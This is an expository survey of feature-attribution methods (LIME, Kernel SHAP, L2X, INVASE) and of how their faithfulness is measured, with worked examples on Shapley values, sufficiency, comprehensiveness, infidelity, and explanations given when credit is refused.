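# Testing whether per-sample feature attributions are faithful: trained selectors compared with LIME and SHAP

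## How LIME, SHAP and trained selectors explain a prediction

Feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by stating how much each part of the input contributed to it. Deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees often predict well, but nobody can read from their parameters why one patient received a high risk score or one applicant a low credit rating. Attribution methods try to supply the reason afterwards, and two of them, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), came into wide use. A rival approach, in use since 2018, trains a second neural network to pick out the features that mattered. The methods often disagree about the same prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many of these disagreements to mathematical choices that users rarely see. Users therefore need a way to check whether an explanation is faithful,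 meaning that it accurately represents what the model relied on for that input.

The model being explained is called the target model, f. It takes an input x with d features, such as the laboratory values in a patient's record, the words of a review or the patches of an image, and returns an output, usually a probability for each of several classes. An attribution is a list of d numbers, each giving how much one feature counted for or against the output. A selection is a subset of the features marked as important for that input, without scores. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, gives the example of a model that predicts flu. The explanation shows sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. With a number for each feature, this explanation would be an attribution. A selection would only name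 the features, without showing which weighed more.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe a selection as a coarse attribution, in which importance is all or nothing. They also showed that 26 explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP, L2X and INVASE, all withhold some of the features and observe the effect on the prediction. Most models cannot run on an incomplete input, so each withheld feature needs a replacement value, which may be zero, an average, or a value drawn from other data. Twenty features have over a million subsets, so a method has to use a sample of them or train a network to propose good ones.

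### Querying the model around one input

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It is model-agnostic because it needs only the target model's inputs and outputs, so it works on both neural networks and decision forests. It assumes that a model too complicated to describe everywhere may still behave almost linearly near a given input.

LIME first rewrites the input as a row of on–off switches, x′. A text gets one switch per word, and an image gets one per "super-pixel", a contiguous patch of similar pixels. With every switch on, the row represents the original input. LIME then generates altered copies. For each copy, it randomly chooses how many switches to leave on, then which ones. Switching off a word deletes it, and switching off a patch greys it out. For tabular data, as Covert and colleagues describe the software, switching off a feature replaces its value with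 a different random one (by default, a continuous feature gets a value from a different quantile range).

The target model processes every altered copy z, and its outputs f(z) become the data for a regression. Ribeiro and colleagues use 5,000 copies in one of their examples. Copies close to the original count for more. Each has the weight π<sub>x</sub>(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance (cosine distance for text, Euclidean distance for images) and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. To these weighted data LIME fits a linear model g(z′) = w·z′, where z′ is the row of switches behind the copy z. The explanation is the solution of

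$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

Here G is the set of permitted explanations, which are linear models. The first term measures how badly the linear model misses the target model's outputs near x. The second, Ω, keeps the explanation short by being zero when at most K weights are nonzero and infinite otherwise. Searching every set of K words or patches would take too long, so LIME picks K features with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. The attribution consists of those K weights, with zeros for all other features.

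The user or the software has to judge which distance, width σ, limit K and replacement values to use. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. If the target model is highly nonlinear even close to x, no linear model will approximate it well there. The switches may also be unable to express what matters. For example, the presence or absence of single patches cannot explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. Part of the failure can be measured as the regression's error on the altered copies, which LIME can report to the user with the weights.

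Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, kept LIME's additive form and derived the weights from three requirements. The scores plus a base value must equal the target model's output for x. A feature missing from the input must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score must not fall. They proved that only the Shapley values meet all three requirements. Lloyd Shapley devised these values in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players.

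Let v(S) be the expected output of the target model when only the features in the subset S are known, and let F be the set of all d features. The Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in the output when feature i is added to the features in S. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change from adding the feature, taken over all orderings. Suppose a flu model's expected output is 0.1 with no features known, 0.3 with sneezing alone, 0.2 with headache alone and 0.8 with both. Sneezing raises the output by 0.2 if it is added first and by 0.6 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.4. Headache raises it by 0.1 or 0.5, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The base value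 of 0.1 plus the two Shapley values equals the full output of 0.8.

The attributions depend on v(S), and so on what "only these features are known" means. SHAP defines this as the conditional expectation, E[f(X) | X<sub>S</sub> = x<sub>S</sub>], which is the average output over inputs that share the known values. Few data sets contain enough such inputs to estimate it directly, so Kernel SHAP, the model-agnostic version, assumes that the absent features are independent of the known ones. It fills in the absent features with values from other examples in the data and averages the target model's outputs over these hybrids. A shortcut that needs even less computation replaces each absent feature with its average value, which Lundberg and Lee justify by also assuming that the model is linear. Sarpong and Commey point out that filling in values from the whole data set is equivalent to conditioning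 on the known values only when the features are independent. In real data they seldom are, and the hybrids can then include combinations such as a toddler's height with an adult's weight.

The formula also runs over every subset, which is out of the question for more than a few dozen features. Kernel SHAP gets round this with a result that links Shapley's formula to LIME's regression. Lundberg and Lee showed that a linear fit of LIME's kind returns exactly the Shapley values if one drops the penalty Ω and replaces the closeness weights by

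$$\pi(z')=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)},$$

where |z′| is the number of switches that are on. With four features, a copy that keeps one or three of them has weight 0.25 and a copy that keeps two has weight 0.125. The weight is infinite for the empty row and for the full one, which forces the linear model to match the target model exactly at both ends. In practice Kernel SHAP draws a sample of these rows, queries the target model on each and solves one weighted least-squares problem for all the scores at once. Applied to the two symptoms above, the regression gives back 0.4 and 0.3.

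LIME and Kernel SHAP are closely related and differ mainly in their weights. LIME's weights fall with distance from the input, so the copies that count most are usually those with few features missing. The Shapley weights are symmetric, so copies with almost everything missing count as much as copies with almost nothing missing. Covert and colleagues add that with equal weights on all subsets and no penalty, the same regression returns the Banzhaf values, another measure from game theory. The choice of weights therefore determines which definition of importance the regression recovers.

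### Training a network to choose the features

A selector is a neural network that takes an input and outputs a selection of its features in a single pass. There are no known correct selections to train it on, so it is usually trained with a second network, the predictor, which receives only the selected features and predicts the output from them. If the predictor does well, the selection presumably contained the information it needed. L2X and INVASE both rely on this reasoning, and *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) builds on the same pairing.

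Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X. The user fixes a number k, and the selector has to choose k features for every input. Y stands for the target model's own response, distributed according to the class probabilities P<sub>m</sub>(Y | x) that the target model assigns. The aim is to maximise the mutual information between the selected features and that response:

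$$\max_{\mathcal{E}}\ I(X_S;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad S\sim\mathcal{E}(X),\ |S|=k .$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The symbol 𝓔 stands for the selection rule, which may be random. Chen and colleagues prove that, for each input, the ideal rule picks the k features that leave the target model's output least surprising, on average, to someone who knows only those features.

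This is hard to compute for two reasons. The first is that P<sub>m</sub>(Y | x<sub>S</sub>), the distribution of the target model's answer given only some of the features, is unknown. L2X uses the predictor to estimate it. For any estimate Q, the average of log Q cannot exceed the average of log P<sub>m</sub>, and the two are equal only when Q is exactly right. This gives a lower bound on the mutual information, called the variational bound, which training raises by improving the predictor's estimate and the selection at the same time. L2X uses a single predictor network for all subsets. Its input is always full length, with zeros in place of the features the selector left out.

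The other obstacle is that choosing a feature is a yes-or-no act. Gradient-based training needs small changes in a network's weights to produce small changes in the result, and a feature that is either in or out does not oblige. Nor can L2X try every subset, since a review of 100 words has about 75 million subsets of five. It therefore draws soft selections during training. The selector gives every feature a score. A technique known as the Gumbel-softmax trick adds random noise to the scores and converts them into d numbers between zero and one, nearly all of whose weight falls on one feature. L2X makes k such draws and keeps, for each feature, the largest of its k numbers. The result, V, is close to a row with k ones and zeros elsewhere (fewer ones, if two draws land on the same feature). Multiplying the input by V leaves the chosen features almost intact and shrinks the others towards zero.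 With θ for the selector's parameters, α for the predictor's and ζ for the noise, the objective becomes

$$\max_{\theta,\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{X,\zeta}\Bigl[\sum_{y}\mathbb{P}_m(y\mid X)\,\log g_\alpha\bigl(V(\theta,\zeta)\odot X,\;y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first factor is the target model's probability for class y on the complete input. The second is the logarithm of the predictor's probability for y on the masked input. Training requires only inputs and the target model's outputs on them, not true labels.

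The fixed k is an awkward feature of this design. One X-ray may show its diagnosis in a single spot while another needs six regions, and with k at four the first explanation contains padding and the second has gaps. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number vary by charging for each feature. For every input, INVASE looks for the subset that solves

$$\min_{S}\ \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(Y\mid X=x)\,\big\|\,p(Y\mid X_S=x_S)\bigr)+\lambda\,|S| .$$

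The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the prediction from the selected features differs from the prediction from all of them. It is zero when the two predictions are the same. The second term adds a penalty λ for every selected feature, so adding a feature lowers the total only if it reduces the divergence by more than λ. The user has to choose λ instead of k, and Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) note in *Explainability as statistical inference* that a good value is difficult to find in practice.

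INVASE trains with hard selections. Its selector outputs a separate probability for each feature, and a biased coin toss with that probability determines whether the feature is kept. Because the coin tosses block the gradient, INVASE uses the actor–critic method from reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trying actions and receiving a score for each. The score depends on a third network, the baseline, which predicts from the full input. According to *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024), the difference in loss between the predictor and the baseline scales the selector's update. Pranoy Panda's walk-through of *INVASE* (2021) gives this difference as the logarithm of the ratio of the baseline's probability for the correct class to the predictor's.

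For example, suppose the baseline gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the predictor gives it 0.6 from three features, and λ is 0.1. The loss is ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.3, or about 0.71. If a fourth feature raises the predictor's probability to 0.8, the loss falls to ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.4, or about 0.52, and the larger selection becomes more probable. A fifth feature that raises the probability only to 0.82 would increase the loss to about 0.59.

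It is less clear what INVASE explains. In the original procedure, the predictor and the baseline both train on the true labels, and there is no separate target model. Covert and colleagues therefore treat the predictor as the model being explained. Senetaire and colleagues instead class INVASE with L2X, as a method that explains a given model through a substitute. The procedure can serve either purpose, depending on whether Y is the recorded label or the output of a target model. A selector trained on labels finds the features that carry information about the outcome, so it cannot detect when a target model ignores some of those features or relies on an irrelevant one.

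### From scores to a subset

To compare an attribution with a selection, researchers usually convert the attribution into a selection with the top-k rule, which ranks the features by score and keeps the k highest. L2X uses soft random draws only in training. To explain a prediction, it applies the top-k rule to the selector's weights. The same rule can be applied to INVASE's probabilities, but keeping the features whose probabilities exceed a cut-off, such as one half, would preserve the varying selection sizes that INVASE was designed to allow.

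A selection doesn't record the signs of attributions, so applying the rule requires choosing whether to rank features by absolute size or signed value. In the flu example, ranking by absolute size may keep the absence of fatigue, while ranking by signed value puts it last. Either is defensible, but the first favors features that moved the prediction in either direction, while the second favors those that supported it. The rule also discards the distances between scores, so a feature just below the cut looks the same as one that had no effect.

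The k features with the highest scores may not form the best set of k. Suppose features A and A′ are copies of each other. Either one adds 0.6 to the expected output, having both adds nothing more, and an unrelated feature B adds 0.25. The Shapley formula divides the 0.6 equally, so A and A′ score 0.3 each and B scores 0.25. The top two features, A and A′, together add only 0.6, while A and B would add 0.85. L2X's objective favours A and B because it scores the subset as a whole. Shapley attribution would therefore do worse in a comparison that rewards informative subsets, even though its scores are correct.

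### What the fitting has to match

LIME and Kernel SHAP explain each new input by querying the target model on altered copies of it, thousands of times by Chen and colleagues' estimate. L2X trains its selector once on a whole data set, then explains each input with one pass through the selector and no queries to the target model. Single-pass methods can also produce attributions instead of selections. FastSHAP, which Senetaire and colleagues mention, trains a network to output Shapley values in one pass.

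The more important difference is whether the scores are fitted to the target model's outputs on perturbed inputs. LIME and Kernel SHAP perturb the input, record the target model's outputs, and fit scores whose sums match those outputs as closely as possible. L2X runs the target model only on complete, unaltered inputs, and trains a separate predictor to recover its outputs from the selected features. The L2X objective therefore doesn't measure whether the target model's output would change if the unselected features were removed. Because the selector and predictor train together, the selector can even learn to signal the output through its choice of features, a problem known as encoding.

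Because a selector is fitted over a whole data set, it can also minimise its total loss while explaining a few unusual inputs badly. LIME solves a separate problem for each input and so gives a separate error for each. Chen and colleagues see the global fit as an advantage because the selector takes account of how the inputs are distributed. Another advantage they give is that L2X, unlike LIME and SHAP, does not have to break the prediction down into a sum of separate effects.

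Suppose a patient record lists body temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the target model uses only the Celsius entry. LIME and Kernel SHAP alter one entry while leaving the other unchanged. Altering the Fahrenheit entry never changes the output, so Kernel SHAP gives it a score of zero, and LIME should give it a score close to zero. L2X's training objective favors neither entry, because the predictor can reconstruct the model's output from either one. Training is only part of the cause of this difference, because SHAP also divides the credit equally between the two entries if it computes its conditional expectations exactly. Covert and colleagues show that perfectly correlated features then receive the same score. Whether naming the Fahrenheit entry is a mistake depends on whether the user wants to know which values the model uses or which information is enough to reproduce its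 output.

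## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness (how accurately it represents what the target model relied on) from its plausibility (how convincing it looks to people). An explanation can have either property without the other. One of their examples is a text generator that learns from human-written justifications and attaches a justification to each prediction. This training may well make its justifications sound right, but nothing in it ties them to how the model reached its output.

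The difference matters when somebody acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it. The judge would weigh reasons the model never used and have no cause for suspicion.

Human approval therefore cannot serve as a test of faithfulness. People who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. Comparing an explanation with the words annotators mark as important doesn't work either, because those words show what a model ought to use, and a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may have to name something absurd. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users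 would make good decisions because they could tell from the highlights when to trust the model, even though the highlights would not show how the model made its predictions.

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) lists the paper that introduced SHAP among those that mix faithfulness with plausibility. In the SHAP paper's user study, participants divided credit among three people who earn money according to the highest score any of them achieves. Camburu and colleagues report that the scores were 5, 4 and 0, and that every participant divided the credit as 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. They object that the SHAP paper gives neither the number of participants nor their instructions. In any case, the result concerns people's sense of a fair division, so it belongs under plausibility.

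There is no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

Tests that remove features assume that each feature contributes independently, which is false whenever features interact. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is simpler than the model and loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which it is wrong. They propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

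### The data, the target model and the predictor

The features a trained selector picks may be faithful to the data, to the target model, or to the selector's own predictor. For example, in some hospital records a low oxygen level raises the risk of death, but the target model has learned to use the patient's ward, since the sickest patients are in intensive care. The selector picks the bed number, from which its predictor can infer the ward and so the target model's output. An explanation faithful to the data would pick the oxygen level, one faithful to the target model would pick the ward, and one faithful to the predictor would pick the bed number.

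Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, express the choice between data and model as a choice of probability distribution. The explanation method looks for features that predict y well under some joint distribution q(y, x). To explain the data, q is the distribution of the population from which the records came. To explain a model with parameters θ, q becomes

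$$q(y,x)=F(x)\,p_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where F is the distribution of the inputs and p<sub>θ</sub> gives the model's output probabilities. In practice, one keeps the inputs, discards the recorded labels and draws new labels from the model. If the model gives a patient a 30% risk of death, the label is "died" in 30% of the draws, whatever happened to the patient.

L2X's objective weights each class by the target model's probability, so it explains the model. Senetaire and colleagues point out that replacing those probabilities with the data's own distribution makes the same objective explain the data.

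The predictor is easy to confuse with the target model. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) count models that first select a snippet and then predict from it as inherently faithful, because the predictor sees only that snippet. That reasoning applies when the predictor is the model in use. In L2X, the target model has already made its prediction from the complete input, and the predictor is only a substitute for it. The selector is therefore trained for fidelity as measured by the substitute, as Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) note in *Have We Learned to Explain?* Jacovi and Goldberg would test even the select-then-predict models, since they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof.

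### A feature the model never uses

Drawing the labels from the target model does not by itself show which features the model uses. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal version of the Celsius and Fahrenheit example. Two binary features are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. A selection that names only x₂ predicts the output perfectly under both the data distribution and Puli and colleagues' model distribution. The selection is still wrong about what the model uses, because changing x₂ alone never changes the output.

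SHAP with exact conditional expectations splits the credit between two such features. When both features are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average of 0.5, and the Shapley values divide that difference. If v(S) is the conditional expectation, knowing that x₂ is 1 implies that x₁ is also 1, so the expected output rises to 1. Feature x₂ therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.25, the same as that of x₁. If the method instead fills in x₁ from other records without regard to x₂, as Kernel SHAP does, knowing x₂ leaves the expected output at 0.5, so x₂ scores zero and x₁ gets the full 0.5.

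Janzing and colleagues hold that only the second calculation is right. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world, so an explanation should measure how the output responds when someone sets one input and lets the others vary as they usually do. On this view, Kernel SHAP's independence assumption, which its inventors offered as an approximation, gives the correct quantity, and approximating the conditional expectation more closely makes the method worse. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) makes the same point with an axiom called Dummy, which requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not use. Its example is a linear model that predicts diabetes using only three of ten variables. Shapley values computed against a fixed baseline give the other seven zero, but those based on conditional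 expectations can give unused variables large scores.

The drawback is that the model has to process inputs that never occur, here (1, 0) and (0, 1). Someone who cares only about real inputs could reply that a model computing x₁ and a model computing x₂ are indistinguishable in use. If the assumption that models with the same predictions reason alike is applied only to inputs that occur, it even requires the two models to have the same explanation.

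### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither conditional expectations nor the hybrid method is the right way to compute Shapley values in general. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey records of 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, but conditional expectations still gave it credit because it correlates with features the model uses. The hybrid method gave it none. The credit from conditional expectations is false as a description of the model's inputs, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute its builders left out.

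In their case for being true to the model, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lender LendingClub to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The ranking from the hybrid method lowered the predicted log-odds of default far more than the ranking from conditional expectations. This result was close to guaranteed because, for a linear model, the hybrid method gives feature i the value β<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>i</sub>), where β<sub>i</sub> is its coefficient and μ<sub>i</sub> its average, which is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the feature moves to its average.

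The case for being true to the data comes from cancer research. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional expectations spread credit across such groups and recovered more of the 40 genes than the hybrid method did. Replacing the Lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and keeping the hybrid method worked about as well. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

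A biologist looking for genes doesn't care which of several equally accurate models was fitted, but an applicant rejected by a bank needs an explanation that is faithful to the model the bank uses. Both uses of attribution are legitimate, though Chen, Janizek and colleagues consider faithfulness to the model the right aim for most explanation work. Selectors such as L2X suit the biologist's purpose rather than the applicant's, even when they are trained on the target model's outputs, because they can choose any feature that carries information about those outputs, whether or not the model uses it.

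### Three measures and the claims they test

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by altering the input and observing how the target model's score changes. Let s(x) be the score, such as a probability, of the class that the model predicts for the original input x. This class stays fixed when the input is altered.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined infidelity for an attribution φ as

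$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\bigr)^{2}\Bigr].$$

I is a random perturbation subtracted from the input. The product φ<sup>⊤</sup>I is the change in the score that the attribution predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual change. Infidelity is the mean squared error between the two, so lower is better. It tests whether an attribution's numbers predict how the score responds to changes in the input. A selection of features alone has no such numbers, so infidelity does not apply to it directly.

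The user has to choose the distribution of the perturbation I, and that choice can determine which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that if I removes features with the same weights as Kernel SHAP, relative to a baseline of zero, the attribution with the lowest infidelity, multiplied by the input, equals the Shapley values. If I shifts one feature by a vanishingly small amount, the best attribution is the gradient. Low infidelity for SHAP under the first kind of perturbation therefore shows only that the software has computed the Shapley values accurately.

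For selections, DeYoung and colleagues defined sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

Here x<sup>R</sup> keeps only the selected features R, and x<sup>∖R</sup> is the input without them. Suppose a classifier gives a review's predicted class a probability of 0.9 from the full text, 0.85 from the selected words alone and 0.3 from the remaining words. Sufficiency is then 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.6. A low sufficiency score is evidence that the selected features are enough to produce the model's output. A high comprehensiveness score is evidence that the output depended on those features and that the rest of the input cannot replace them. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the selected features raises the probability of the predicted class. To score an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues select its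 highest-ranked words, and they also average each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. They offered both measures as simple first proposals and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

The choice of what replaces a removed feature matters as much as the formula, so the choice disputed for Shapley values is also a setting in this test. In the earlier example, the two features are equal and the selection names only x₂. If a removed feature becomes 0, keeping x₂ alone turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), the output falls from 1 to 0, and sufficiency is 1, the worst possible value. If the evaluator instead replaces x₁ with a value consistent with x₂ = 1, the output stays at 1 and sufficiency is a perfect 0.

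### Shares of the output and sufficient sets

Even with an agreed baseline and independent features, an attribution and a selection can differ without either being wrong. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1, and both are 1 in the input. With a baseline of 0, whichever feature is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.5. The smallest sufficient selection contains only one feature, which can be either x₁ or x₂.

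If the model instead requires both features to be 1, whichever feature is added second raises the output, so the Shapley values are again 0.5 and 0.5. They therefore cannot distinguish a model where either feature is enough from one where both are necessary. The smallest sufficient selection can, since it contains one feature in the first model and two in the second. But in the first model it leaves out the spare feature, and a user who sees only x₁ may conclude that changing x₁ would change the output. In that model, the selection {x₁} has a perfect sufficiency of 0 but the worst comprehensiveness, also 0, because x₂ keeps the output at 1 without x₁.

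LIME may give a third answer. Both scores approach zero if its regression includes a constant term and its weights fall off so quickly that the copy with both features missing hardly counts, because removing just one feature makes no difference near this input.

*Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia et al., 2019) calls the two kinds of explanation feature-additive and feature-selective. An additive explanation gives each feature a weight, and the weights sum approximately to the model's output. Each weight describes the feature's average contribution over a neighbourhood of altered inputs. A selective explanation describes only the input x, using a subset of its features S(x), ideally small, for which f(S(x)) ≈ f(x). LIME and SHAP are additive, while L2X and INVASE are selective, although L2X's training never runs the target model on the selected features alone.

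Their example is a model that rates a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. One review calls the film nice and then very good, so its rating is 0.9. The smallest sufficient selection is "very" and "good". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very", because "nice" would take over if "good" disappeared, while "very" is useless by itself. The top-k rule with k = 2 therefore turns the attribution into "good" and "nice". The two pairs score as follows when removal means deleting the words:

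| Selected words | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "very", "good" | 0 | 0.2 |
| "good", "nice" | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Sufficiency favours the selective explanation, while comprehensiveness favours the pair taken from the Shapley values, so reporting only one of these measures in effect decides which kind of explanation wins. Camburu and colleagues therefore warn that the comparisons of L2X with LIME and SHAP in the L2X and INVASE papers "may not be coherent", although they later ran such a comparison themselves. Their 2020 paper adds that the two kinds of explanation happen to agree on the synthetic data sets used in those comparisons.

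For some models, neither kind of explanation fully shows how the model reached its prediction. Another of their examples is a model that rates a beer by adding up scores for its amazing appearance, good smell and bad taste. The smell and taste scores cancel exactly, so "amazing" and "appearance" are sufficient, and the smallest selection omits four words that the model took into account. The Shapley values include those words, but they give "smell" 0.15 and "taste" 0.03, which doesn't show that the two aspects count equally and cancel. Camburu and colleagues suggest showing users both explanations.

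### One model, three rankings

Two measures conflict in the film review example. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all contradict one another on a single model and input. In their example, the input has four on–off features, all on, and the model gives it a score of 20. Switching off one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three attributions, selecting the top two features from each. They measure infidelity by switching off one feature at a time.

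| Attribution | Top two | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different attribution first. The first attribution matches the four single-feature drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero, but it has the worst sufficiency because features 1 and 2 alone score only 1 out of 20. Features 2 and 3 have the best sufficiency of the three pairs, with a score of 7. Features 3 and 4 have the highest comprehensiveness because removing them leaves only features 1 and 2, which score 1. Dividing every score by 20 would turn the scores into probabilities without changing any ranking. The model is not erratic either, since switching a feature on never lowers its score.

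The measures conflict partly because infidelity here tests single features, while the other two test pairs. That difference does not explain the reversal between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which use the same pairs and the same baseline. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how common they are with real models.

Shanklin and colleagues describe any measure of this family by three choices:

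$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega;s)\bigr].$$

The distribution ν determines which altered inputs to compare with x, the assessment ℓ determines which model responses count in favour of the explanation e, and the aggregation 𝒜 combines the assessments into one number. Comprehensiveness uses one altered input and takes the drop in the score as the assessment, so there is nothing to average. Infidelity uses random altered inputs, takes the negative squared error as the assessment, and averages the results. Eight published measures have been rewritten in this form, but tests that retrain the model do not fit it.

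They conclude that the measures disagree because "accurate" doesn't specify what an explanation should be accurate about. Selecting features can mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. An attribution can be used to predict changes in the score, rank features or choose a subset of them. More precise measurement cannot settle which meaning is intended, so the choice has to depend on how the explanation will be used.

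### Reasons for refusing credit

Their test case is the notice an American lender must send when it refuses credit, stating the "principal reasons". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values. Their method groups related features into factors and compares the applicant's score with that of an approved reference profile. It then divides the difference among the factors and names those with the largest shares.

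The choice of reference profile is open. The bank's researchers illustrated their method with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every predictor, though they also discussed others. Shanklin and colleagues prefer an approved profile close to the borderline, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of approval. The official interpretation of the lending rules supports them to some extent, since one of its sample methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score.

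It is harder to decide how an explanation should treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

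Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but fail in another. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors score zero, just as removing x₁ or x₂ alone changed nothing in the model that needed only one of them. The rules require the lender to name the actual principal reasons, but they do not specify how to rank factors that act together, and Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a ranking rule.

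## Tests in which the important features are known in advance

Researchers use sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity to infer what the target model relied on from its response to altered inputs, because they have no known correct answer to compare against. In a known-answer test, they instead set up a case in which they know the relevant features in advance, then check whether the explanation method finds them.

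To know the important features in advance, researchers can generate data from a formula that uses only certain features and train an ordinary network on it, or they can choose or build a model whose relevant features follow from its construction. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) point out in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that a formula identifies the features that matter in the data, which may not be the ones the network uses.

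### Classifiers simple enough to read

In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on models that people can read directly. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on two sets of 2,000 product reviews, one of books and one of DVDs, keeping 400 reviews in each set for testing. They limited each classifier to ten words per review, and the words it used became the reference answer. Each explanation method then named up to ten words and was scored on recall, the fraction of the reference words it found.

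LIME used 15,000 altered copies per review and averaged more than 90% recall for both classifiers on both sets. A greedy method, which repeatedly removes the most influential word until the prediction changes, did much worse on the decision trees, because removing one word from a tree's input often leaves its output unchanged. A third method approximated the classifier over the whole data set and ranked words by the gradient of the approximation. Its recall was low, probably because it is hard to approximate a function of so many words everywhere at once.

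Recall is a lenient score. If a prediction depended on four words, an explanation that lists those four and six irrelevant ones gets a perfect score, and the signs and sizes of LIME's weights don't affect it. Logistic regression also suits LIME, since it is a linear model with a curve applied to its output. The decision trees are a harder test, but Camburu and colleagues object that models this simple may not represent the large networks people want explained.

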